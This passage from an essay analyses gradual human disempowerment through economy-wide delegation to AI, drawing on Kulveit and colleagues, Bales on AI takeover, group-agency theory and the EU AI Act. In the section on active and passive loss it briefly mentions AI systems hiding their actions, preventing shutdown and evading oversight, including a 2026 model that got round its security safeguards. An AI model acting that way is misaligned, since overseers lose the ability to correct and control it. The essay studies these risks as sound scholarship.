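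Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder and a more severe result. In the milder one, people may be comfortable and even richer than today, but the share of income that goes to their labour falls towards zero, and more and more of the economy serves AI operations such as huge computing centres. In the severe one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until some people can't afford necessities. The researchers write that the drift towards either result could occur while every AI system successfully pursues the goal it was given, which is also how things went wrong for the ten firms.

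Kulveit and colleagues think that taxing AI profits and sharing out the money would move the problem somewhere else. Citizens would depend on the state for income, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Companies that profit from AI would also have the money to lobby against the tax, much as tobacco companies spent decades influencing policy and public opinion.

### Whether implicit influence was tracking

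The earlier example of a smelter that filled a village with smoke shows how much implicit influence might matter. The villagers could come to hate the smoke twice as much without affecting the output of tin, but the example assumed that none of them worked at the smelter.

Suppose 200 people live in the village and a filter that removes the smoke costs £15 a day. Each villager would pay s pounds a day to be rid of the smoke, so the village would benefit from the filter once s passes £0.075. Suppose the smelter's workers could find similar jobs elsewhere, so the owner has to pay each of them an extra s pounds a day to stay. If 20 villagers work there, the smoke adds 20s pounds a day to her wage bill, and she buys the filter once s passes £0.75. If she automates the plant and keeps only two engineers, she buys it once s passes £7.50.

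| Villagers who work at the smelter | Value of s above which the owner buys the filter |
|---|---|
| 200 | £0.075 |
| 20 | £0.75 |
| 2 | £7.50 |
| 0 | She never buys it |

With P villagers, L workers and a filter that costs F, the owner ignores the harm when

F/P < s < F/L.

As the objection claims, the smelter run by people fails the tracking test unless the whole village works there. But automation makes the failure much worse, because with no local workers the harm can grow without limit and still not affect what the owner does. Tracking comes in degrees, so an economy that always tracked badly can still get much worse at it.

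The calculation depends on the workers being able to leave. If the smelter were the only employer nearby, they would have to put up with the smoke for the same pay. Delegation to AI elsewhere could also make it hard for them to leave, even if the smelter never automated, because there would be fewer other jobs to take. The villagers could pool their money to buy the filter themselves, but each would be better off if the others paid, and they would have less money if they had lost their wages.

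The objection is stronger on a stricter reading of the tracking condition. The owner responds to her wage bill, which happens to rise with the harm to some of the villagers. Her response is like that of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow. An economy that needs healthy, willing workers will seem to respond to people's health only for as long as it needs them. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar comparison with evolution. Natural selection often leaves animals healthy and well fed, but only because such animals have more offspring. On this view, the economy never tracked the moral reasons, and AI only makes that failure visible.

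This seems right about the *need* for people but not about their *consent*, and Kulveit and colleagues include both in implicit influence. A soldier may refuse to fire on a crowd, or a clerk may refuse to falsify a record, because it is wrong. A moral reason then changes what happens through that person's own judgment, which is much closer to what Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven had in mind. Engineers could presumably build machines that also refuse such orders. But we can hold a soldier or a clerk to account for what they did, even if we can't hold anyone to account for the whole. If machines replace them, there are fewer people to whom we can trace any part of the result.

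### Influence and the chance of control

A worker who threatens to leave the smelter has some influence over the smoke, because her actions slightly affect the owner's costs. She doesn't control the smoke, because she can't decide how much there will be. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues describe is a loss of influence in this sense, and they mostly use that word.

But people can turn influence into control. If 20 workers agree to walk out on the same day, the smelter stops, so they can demand the filter even when the smoke costs the owner little in wages. If they have never done this, they are like the forest ranger with dry matches, who could have stopped the fire but didn't decide to. Once the plant is automated, all 200 villagers could protest together and the smelter would run as before, which makes them like a ranger with wet matches. So when the owner automates, the villagers can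 lose an important power, even if they never used it to control the smoke.

People without jobs could still vote, and a council could still order a factory owner to install a filter. This is probably the best reason to doubt that losing implicit influence would be disastrous. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that governments have listened to voters partly because they needed them, and the rentier states are their main evidence. That evidence is suggestive but mixed. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is, so governments don't always stop listening when they gain a large income from something other than taxes. But Norwegians still do most of the country's work, pay taxes and staff its police, so Norway doesn't show what would happen if a government needed its citizens for none of these things.

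### Whether people would resist

The Czech philosopher Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that accounts like this one treat people as onlookers. He agrees that the gradual scenarios describe feedback, but only the kind in which each loss of influence leads to the next. He says they leave out negative feedback that slows a process down, such as strikes, riots, new political parties and hostile laws. He thinks such resistance makes a smooth slide into disempowerment unlikely.

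He points to the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, the farm labourers who destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded rules on AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are skilled professionals, who may be better at organising than earlier victims of automation. Other people will depend on AI companies for their living and defend them, so he expects conflict between the two groups.

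He also argues that people may react before the technology arrives. He uses the term "social singularity" for a break in social life caused by the mere expectation of very advanced AI. A prediction that AI will take over could then stop it from doing so, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail.

If he is right, the economy would continue to respond to people's reasons, since resistance is one way a harm can change the outcome. But the examples also support Kulveit and colleagues. Jedlička says that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived, and the screenwriters went on strike while studios still needed writers. Resistance would be most effective early on, when people may not yet see much to resist. Jedlička also concedes that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, people might no longer be able to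 resist effectively.

Kulveit and colleagues don't quite assume that people will be passive. They ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer "not necessarily", because the economic pressure to replace people also affects politics and public opinion. They list ways to intervene, such as taxing AI revenue and limiting the property that AI systems may own, and say that action is still possible. However, they say little about how a conflict over these measures would go.

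Jedlička's other main criticism is that countries will respond to AI differently. He thinks the European Union may be better able to absorb job losses because of its social insurance and labour laws, and that the Chinese state can restrict AI if it wants to. This makes a "global and permanent" loss of influence less certain. Kulveit and colleagues partly answer this by arguing that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their people's influence, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

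### How much people would lose

Kulveit and colleagues think that gradual disempowerment could plausibly end in human extinction. Their argument about wages and bargaining supports a much weaker conclusion more easily, which is that people would have less say. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three things that can happen to people who lose power:

- **Domination**: somebody else holds illegitimate power over them.
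- **Incapacitation**: they lose the ability to build a good life, with food, shelter, friendships and so on.
- **Disenfranchisement**: humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation.

Bales writes about AI systems that actively seize power and sets the gradual route aside, but his distinctions apply to it too. He points out that the power to do things isn't a fixed quantity that people must divide. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth and also enables her patients to do more. So even if AI systems come to do most of the world's work, it doesn't follow that people can do less than before.

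The milder result Kulveit and colleagues describe seems to be disenfranchisement without incapacitation. Bales gives an extreme example, in which people keep most of the Earth's resources and live well while AI systems decide what happens in the rest of the galaxy. He doesn't settle whether this counts as disempowerment, since that depends partly on whether the outcome would be bad.

Kulveit and colleagues need a further step to get from there to incapacitation. A person who kept a small share of a very rich economy could still live well. They warn against relying on owning capital, citing Millidge's point that English landowners started out rich but still lost power to industrial entrepreneurs. But few of those landowners went hungry, so their example is better evidence that wealthy people can lose influence than that they can lose their livelihoods.

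Bales concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment follow only from very strong assumptions, such as that some AI systems will have goals no amount of resources would satisfy. He finds the existing arguments for these assumptions speculative. His conclusion doesn't directly undermine Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because competition between firms could push people out even if every AI system had a modest goal. Bales allows that many AI systems with modest goals might together take what people need, but he leaves this for another paper.

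The two papers agree on one point. Bales notes that a very capable AI system would have little to gain from controlling human labour, and so less reason to dominate us. He adds in a footnote that it would also have one less reason to avoid harming us. The smelter owner is in the same position once she has automated, because she no longer tells the villagers what to do and their health no longer affects her costs.

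### Control at different levels

So far, "control" has meant enough control to keep people responsible. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausible goals and reliably achieve them, and their definition doesn't mention responsibility. They add that control is always relative to who has it and at what level. A delivery company doesn't decide how its drivers turn a corner or lift a parcel, but it controls its deliveries if the parcels arrive on time.

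On this account, voluntary delegation is harmless as long as the person who delegates still achieves the goals that matter to her and can change them. Chin and colleagues mention the payments company Klarna, which reported in 2024 that AI assistants were handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. It cut its staff, later admitted that it had gone too far, and started hiring people again. Klarna could change course because there were still people to hire. They also mention a study in which continuous use of AI contributed to a fall in the rate at which doctors found precancerous growths during colonoscopies. If a whole profession lost its skills, its employers might be unable to reverse their decision even if they wanted to.

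This agrees with the tracking test about the ten firms. Each firm controls its own delegation, but the ten together have no shared goal, and no means of reaching one if they had it. It also helps with the objection from ordinary markets. Chin and colleagues say that people could lose control in their sense long before AI, but they keep the idea because control comes in degrees. They discuss Watson and Brezovec, who hold that outsiders can only disturb a social system, never control it. Chin and colleagues reply that if we refuse to call anything control, we can't distinguish people who can steer events towards their goals from people who can't.

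Their account leads to different verdicts in two other cases. The commander who knowingly uses an unlawful weapon is in control because she gets what she wants, whether or not she responds to good reasons or anyone can hold her accountable. The AI planner that nobody could instruct might pass the tracking test, but the people it served would not be in control, because they could not set its goals. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about the sunrise, which humanity wants and reliably gets but does not control.

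They are more permissive about who can have goals. They say mathematics as a field has the goal of discovering truths, which we can infer from what mathematicians do. By the same reasoning, we could say that two German petrol stations had the joint goal of keeping margins high, since their software behaved as if they did. But if the owners never agreed on this goal and didn't know they were pursuing it, saying they jointly controlled the price would make control too easy to have.

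### Active and passive loss

Writers on AI risk often distinguish active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, an AI system works against the people meant to control it, for instance by hiding what it does or preventing them from switching it off. In a passive loss, people stop exercising control without any system resisting them, because they rely on AI so much or understand so little of what it does. The internal OpenAI model that got round its security safeguards in 2026 was a small case of active loss, and economy-wide delegation would be a case of passive loss.

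Voluntary delegation can contribute to both active and passive loss of control. Bales says the case for takeover assumes, among other things, that people will voluntarily hand AI systems a great deal of power. Nobody consents to the seizure that follows, whereas in a passive loss people may consent to every step. Anyone who thinks consent is enough for control will therefore worry only about active loss.

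The two kinds of loss differ less under the tracking and tracing test, because neither of its conditions depends on whether the system resisted. But an active loss may be easier to trace. If a company releases a model after seeing it evade oversight, we know whom to blame. In a passive loss, as with the ten firms, every manager may have a sensible reason for using a system, and every system may work as intended, so there is no faulty one to switch off.

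### Di Nucci's paradox

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci gives a reason to welcome some delegation. According to Chin and colleagues, he argues in *The Control Paradox* (2020) that more control in one place tends to mean less in another. In their example, an employer who dictates every step of solving a difficult problem makes her staff less likely to find the best solution, so she may have to give up control over their methods to gain control over the result. By the same reasoning, a person who hands a task to a system that does it better can end up with more control over what she cares about.

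The tracking condition leads to the same conclusion in simple cases, such as the car that pulls over by itself when its driver stops paying attention. But for meaningful control, the better system must also meet the tracing condition. An employer who gets excellent results from a system that nobody understands has more control over her results but may lack meaningful control of the system.

The paradox is harder to apply to an economy, because the person who gives up control at the lower level may not be the one who gains it at the higher level. Suppose ten shepherds graze their sheep on one common pasture, and each buys a better dog. Each can now bring his flock to the best grass sooner and keep it there longer, so he gains control over his flock by leaving more to the dog. If the pasture can't support ten flocks grazing this efficiently, the grass runs out. A single owner of all ten flocks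 could use the same dogs to keep the sheep off part of the pasture while it recovers, and the paradox would hold for her.

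## Groups, states and publics as controllers

The ten shepherds could save their pasture without selling their flocks to a single owner if they elected a committee to close part of the pasture when the grass ran low, and agreed to obey it. Each would still send out his own dog, but the committee would decide how much grass the ten flocks ate in total. A group might control the total effect of delegation to AI in the same way, if one is organised enough.

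### When a group is an agent

In *Group Responsibility*, List (2019) defends a view he developed with Philip Pettit, that some organised groups are agents in their own right. He defines an agent as anything that represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its surroundings to achieve them, so even a thermostat can be one. To be fit to be held responsible, an agent must also be able to make judgments about right and wrong and act on them, have reasonable access to the relevant information, and have control over its choices. A company or a state can meet these conditions if it has procedures for reaching joint judgments and carrying them out.

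A market has no such procedures. List thinks we have reason to believe in group agents because social scientists can't explain what firms and states do without attributing goals to them. But economists can explain prices by what buyers and sellers want, without attributing a goal to the market itself. A market resembles a thermostat in that the price of tin rises when tin becomes scarce, and people then use less. But even if we say the market's goal is to balance sales and purchases, it has no way to consider whether that balance is good.

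Cooperation doesn't always create a group agent either. Two people carrying a sofa downstairs share an intention, but they don't form a third agent. Likewise, if the ten managers promised each other not to delegate, they would be cooperating, but they would form a group agent only if they also had a way to decide together what to do when circumstances changed.

Organised groups can also reach decisions that none of their members support. In an example List uses, three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breaking a contract. He is liable only if he did the act, the contract prohibited it, and the contract was valid.

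| Question | First judge | Second judge | Third judge | Most judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did he do it? | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Did the contract prohibit it? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Was the contract valid? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Is he liable? | No | No | No | No |

If the court votes on each of the three questions and derives its verdict from the answers, it will find him liable, even though every judge thinks he isn't. So giving the economy a controller could still produce a result that nobody wanted. But the defendant at least knows which body decided against him and on what grounds, and he can appeal, which nobody can do against a market price.

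### Whether the group or its members are in control

Suppose the shepherds' committee closes the north side of the pasture, and a shepherd turns his flock back at the gate. The shepherd acted, so it is not obvious how the committee controlled what happened. Szigeti, in *Collective Responsibility and Group-Control*, examines Pettit's answer, which rests on a comparison with a flask of boiling water. The flask cracks because a particular molecule hits the glass, but because the water is boiling, another molecule would have cracked it if this one hadn't. In Pettit's terms, the boiling "programs for" the crack. Similarly, managers sign a company's contracts, but the company's policy can ensure that if one manager doesn't sign, another will.

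Pettit regards this kind of control as non-causal. It appeals to him because it leaves the manager free to refuse, so both she and the company are responsible for her signing. Szigeti objects that it gives no basis for holding the company responsible. Suppose that people with a certain social background are very likely to commit a certain crime, so that if one doesn't, another will. The statistic "programs for" the crime, but blaming a statistic makes no sense. One could reply that a company writes its own policy, whereas nobody writes a statistic. Szigeti answers that some members wrote the policy on the company's behalf, so we would have to ask how the company controlled those members.

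Neither writer discusses markets, but competition between firms supports Szigeti. If the haulage firm keeps its drivers, a rival with fewer drivers will take its contracts. So the market "programs for" the loss of the six jobs, and if that were enough for control, the market would control how many driving jobs the town has. Pettit could correctly reply that a market is not an agent and has no policy for firms to carry out. But then the company's status as an agent matters more than the guarantee that somebody else would have stepped in. Szigeti also warns that this reply would be circular, because a group needs control before it can count as an agent.

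Szigeti considers whether groups have ordinary causal control. On a common account, one thing causes another if the second would happen with the first and would not happen without it. For example, inflation would fall if the central bank raised interest rates, but not otherwise. A different set of officials could have produced the same decision, so it seems that the bank caused inflation to fall and the individual officials did not. Szigeti concludes that whenever a group has causal control, its members lose it. If the members' actions do make the same difference as the group's, the group adds nothing. Pettit wanted groups to be responsible in addition to their members, but in neither case are they.

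If Szigeti were right, the tracing condition would face a problem, because the better a state controlled its economy, the fewer people we could hold to account for the result. But he acknowledges that some philosophers think a group and its members can both have a causal role. List also offers a test of individual contribution that doesn't require anyone to make a difference. Suppose a council of nine votes seven to two to let firms delegate. No single vote decided the matter, but any five of the seven votes would have been enough, and would not have been enough without each of them. On this test, all seven who voted for it contributed, and they are answerable if they voted knowingly and freely.

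The same test helps with the example in which two or more delegations cause a harm of 40, and no manager could have prevented the harm by not delegating. Any two delegations are enough to cause the harm, and neither would be enough without the other, so all ten managers contributed to it. The town therefore has a reason to hold them to account that we would miss if we asked only what difference each one made, although contributing to the harm does not mean that a manager controlled it.

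### A shared purpose without a procedure

Suppose all ten managers sincerely want to save the town's driving jobs but have no accepted way of making decisions together. In *Group agents, moral competence and duty-bearers*, de Haan (2023) argues that groups like this, which include a riot mob and the pro-life lobby, can't have duties of their own, even if they count as agents.

De Haan argues that it would be unfair to impose duties on an agent that can't control whether it responds to moral reasons. Such control includes being able to change its goals when new facts emerge. He distinguishes positive control, the ability to form and revise one's goals, from negative control, which requires that nobody else can decide at will whether the agent revises them.

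De Haan illustrates negative control with John, whose brain contains a device that lets a scientist block any change of intention. John sets out boating, notices that the boat is leaking oil, and tries to call off the trip, but the scientist stops him. When the oil threatens the fish, John starts catching them to move them to a pond. He then finds a pump that would clean up the spill, and the scientist lets him change his plan. The fish survive, but de Haan thinks it would be unfair to hold John to any moral duties, because the scientist could have prevented him from fulfilling them. Unlike the device in Jones's brain, which would affect a single vote, this one gives the scientist power over every change of intention John might make.

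De Haan argues that groups with only a shared purpose always lack negative control, whereas organised groups may have it. For example, suppose the managers' goal is to keep every driver, and they then learn that some drivers would rather retire. Without a procedure for changing the goal, they can change it only if everyone agrees, so any one manager can keep it fixed. A committee that decides by majority vote could change the goal despite one manager's objection.

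The managers may still have duties to the town. De Haan suggests that saying an unorganised group ought to do something means that its members have individual duties that depend on one another. On this view, each manager ought to hold back if the others do. The contract that takes effect only when all ten have signed would make this a legal duty. Each manager also seems to have some duty to help set up a procedure, since without one they can't find out whether the others are willing.

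### An industry that acts together

A trade association could provide the procedure if it could vote on limits and fine members who broke them. When c is 0.5, it would vote to stop all ten firms from delegating, because each delegation brings in 3 but costs the ten firms 5 in total. If c fell to 0.1, it would let them all delegate again. The outcome would then track the firms' joint interest, and the association's officers would be the people to hold to account.

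But the association would respond only to its members, and what is good for them may be bad for their customers, as the German petrol stations showed. Competition law in the United States and the European Union therefore generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back. EU law allows exceptions for agreements that produce certain improvements and give consumers a fair share of the benefit, but the exceptions can be hard to obtain. In 2013 Dutch energy companies planned to close five old coal-fired power stations together, as part of a wider agreement on energy policy. The Dutch competition authority objected that consumers would lose more from higher electricity prices than they would gain from cleaner air.

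An agreement to keep human drivers would face a similar problem. Customers would pay more for deliveries, while much of the benefit would go to drivers and local shops. An authority whose job is to protect customers may give that benefit little weight. Competition law guards against a real danger, but it also prevents firms from controlling the total even when they all want to and the public would approve. The Dutch government later forced the coal plants to close by setting minimum efficiency standards, because the companies could not lawfully agree to close them themselves.

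### What a state controls

A state can bind firms that never agreed to be bound, including newcomers. Pettit (2019), in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, treats the state as an agent in its own right. The state fits the theory of meaningful human control fairly easily, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow a system to track the reasons of legislators. On tracing, List says that individuals can share responsibility for what a group does if they carry out its decisions, authorise them, or design the organisation. In a state, these individuals would include officials, ministers and the people who draft the laws.

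States mostly control rules, but the results also depend on how firms respond. Germany, for example, controlled when petrol stations could raise their prices but didn't get the prices it hoped for. The choice of rule can greatly affect how much control the state has over the overall result.

Suppose that c is 0.5, that five of the ten firms would each gain 6 from delegating, and that the other five would each gain 3. The town could charge 4.5 for each delegation, which is the total cost that a delegation imposes on the other nine firms. A firm that delegated would then bear a total cost of 5, so only the five firms that gain 6 would do it. The town could instead auction five permits, and the same five firms would buy them. If better AI then raised every firm's gain to 6, all ten would delegate under the charge, but only five could under the permits.

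In this example the charge is better for the firms, who are ahead by 10 in total instead of 5 (counting the charge as money that stays in the town). But only the permits control the number of delegations. This would matter if the harm suddenly became much worse once more than five firms delegated, or if the town wanted to keep some human drivers for other reasons. States already control some totals in this way, for example by limiting the total catch of a fish stock, so they can control some results. However, permits control only what they count, so the town would have decided how many firms may delegate but not how many people they would lay off.

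List also suggests that the state require powerful organisations in high-stakes settings to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they receive a licence. This is meant to prevent cases where a company causes serious harm and nobody is responsible. It might have helped in the case of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry whose sinking in 1987 killed almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the law did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that matched the harm. The proposal would help the town less, because all ten firms could qualify for a licence and still lose 20 between them, since each can answer only for its own decision.

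States also have power mainly within their borders. If the town's own country limits delegation, the supermarket may buy more of its boxes from a factory abroad that has no such limits. Pettit argues that no state dares to give up its power, because it fears that others would take over its land and people, and that there is no agent to whom we could say that the whole system of states ought to change. He is writing about whether states should exist at all, but governments deciding whether to restrict AI also watch their rivals, so they face the same problem as the ten firms.

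### A direction that people accept

Even a state that controls the total may not be doing so on behalf of its people. Pettit defines popular control as influence that also gives direction. Ingham (2015) recounts Pettit's comparison in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* between a man waving his arms in the middle of a junction and a police officer directing traffic. Both influence the traffic, but only the officer controls it, because he imposes a pattern on it. A public that reacts to job losses with boycotts, angry letters and protest votes may be more like the man waving his arms.

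Pettit (2013) says in *Democratic control*, a chapter of *On the People's Terms*, that each person must have a share of influence over the state, and that this influence must be effective and unconditioned, meaning roughly that it doesn't depend on someone else's goodwill. It must also push the state in a direction acceptable to people, or at least to those prepared to live on equal terms with others. Kulveit and colleagues worry that governments listen to people partly because they need people's work and taxes. Influence that rests on this need would not meet Pettit's conditions even today, because it lasts only as long as the need does.

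Pettit thinks that people who have to argue in terms that others find relevant gradually develop shared norms. He thinks a government under popular control may not violate these norms, though he doesn't expect everyone to like every policy. Ingham objects that a policy can comply with every shared norm and still be unacceptable to everyone, because each person also accepts norms that others don't.

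He also shows that such a government can respond perversely when people change their minds. In a version of his example set in the town, the options are to ban firms from replacing drivers, limit the practice, or leave firms free. The government most prefers leaving them free and least prefers a ban.

- At first, Anna and Ben both accept a norm that there must be some restriction, which rules out leaving firms free. Anna also accepts a norm that permits only a ban. The government must respect the norm they share, so it chooses a limit, which Anna finds unacceptable.
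- Anna then changes her mind and adopts a norm that permits only a limit. She drops her other two norms. She and Ben no longer share any norm that rules out leaving firms free, so the government does that.

Anna has come to accept the policy the government had already chosen, and as a result gets one that both she and Ben reject. Ingham proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, always allows such perverse responses unless one citizen's views alone determine policy.

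The example depends on Anna giving up the general norm even though her new one implies it. One could reply that she and Ben still agree, for different reasons, that firms should not be free to replace drivers, and that a government under popular control should respect shared verdicts as well as shared norms. This reply would give the right answer here, but it goes beyond Pettit's model.

The public fits the tracking condition better than the tracing condition. We can ask whether policy would change if people's considered views changed, but it is hard to hold millions of voters to account for the number of driving jobs. Voters are better suited to demanding an account from others. Baum and colleagues treat this as part of responsibility. They argue that the people whose interests an agent's instructions were meant to protect have the power to oblige its principal to justify what happened.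 On this view, ministers would control the number of jobs and answer to the public for it.

### Rules that respond to the total

Financial regulators already use rules that respond to the combined result of many firms' programs. The United States had market-wide trading halts during the crash of May 2010, but they did not trigger because prices did not fall far enough. Under rules in force since 2013, trading in all shares stops for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13%. These two halts apply during most of the trading day. A fall of 20% ends trading until the next day. Another rule keeps each share's price within a band around its recent average and pauses trading in that share if the price stays at the edge of the band.

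Nobody has to know which program caused the fall, or whether any program was faulty, to apply the market-wide halt. Regulators and exchanges decided in advance that a fast enough fall was a reason to stop, and trading now halts for that reason. They also publish the thresholds, so we know whom to ask if the thresholds turn out to be wrong.

The halts give people time, but they do not determine prices. In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, the 7% halt took effect on four days, and share prices reached their lowest point only after the last of them. This isn't necessarily a failure, since investors had good reason to think that companies were worth less. Rules that are sensible for each share can also have combined effects that nobody chose. On 24 August 2015, the rule for single shares paused trading nearly 1,300 times, and the pauses may have made things worse, because traders could not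 easily value funds that held many of the affected shares.

### What Article 14 misses

The best-known legal requirement for human control of AI applies to one system at a time. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee "high-risk" AI systems effectively. They must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for anomalies, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Baum and colleagues explain that Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee, while Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent people.

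These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but a law that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review reported the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Even when they apply, they will cover only part of the problem. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes software that screens job applicants, but not software that sets petrol prices or rents. Extending the list would not be enough. Each owner of a German petrol station could already stop her pricing software, and each of the ten managers can withdraw her agent. They have the stop button that Article 14 asks for, but no good reason to press it alone. An employer's overseer could do her job well and never learn that other employers' software had rejected the same applicants.

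Other provisions of the Act come somewhat closer to covering combined effects. Providers have to keep monitoring their high-risk systems after selling them, so a provider that supplies many employers might notice that the same people are always rejected. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models also have to assess risks to society as a whole. But each provider has to look only at its own products. If ten employers bought similar software from ten providers, none of these duties would require anyone to add up the results.

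### An agenda for a whole sector

Baum and colleagues want the principal to write an agenda before an agent starts work. A government could try to write one for a whole sector, such as haulage. The agenda could set out what delegation is supposed to achieve, which jobs firms may not hand over, and what firms must weigh, such as whether drivers can find other work. It could also include a trigger that, like a trading halt, returns the decision to people. For example, once agents had taken over a tenth of driving jobs, firms would have to stop handing over more jobs until parliament had voted on whether to continue.

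Such an agenda could give somebody the role missing from the case of the ten firms. Baum and colleagues follow the legal philosopher R. A. Duff, who argues that what people must answer for afterwards depends on what they were responsible for beforehand. If a minister takes on the task of keeping the number of driving jobs above a certain level, and has the power to do it, she is answerable when it falls below that level, whereas previously nobody was.

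A pause in delegation would be much harder to run than a trading halt. An exchange knows the price of every stock immediately, but employment statistics arrive late. If the share of jobs taken over by agents doubled every three months and the figures were six months old, the share would be 40% when the government learned that it had reached 10%. To stop at 10%, the government would have to set the trigger at 2.5%. Stock prices can also recover within minutes when trading resumes, whereas a pause in delegation would not bring back workers who had already left.

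AI agents could help with the delay. Baum and colleagues note that a principal's own agenda often includes constraints from above, such as an employer's policy or a regulator's rules. A sector's limit could constrain each firm's agent in the same way. Before withdrawing a job advert, the haulage firm's agent would check in a public register whether the sector had reached its limit, and it would record the job it was taking over. The register would be more up to date than any survey of managers could be.

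But firms would have an incentive to leave things out, so inspectors would have to check the entries. Baum and colleagues warn that agendas and records can satisfy the rules without changing what anyone does. The register would also miss jobs that disappeared without any agent taking them over. If a new haulage firm with no drivers won the old firm's contracts, six jobs would disappear, but the new firm's agent would have no job to record.
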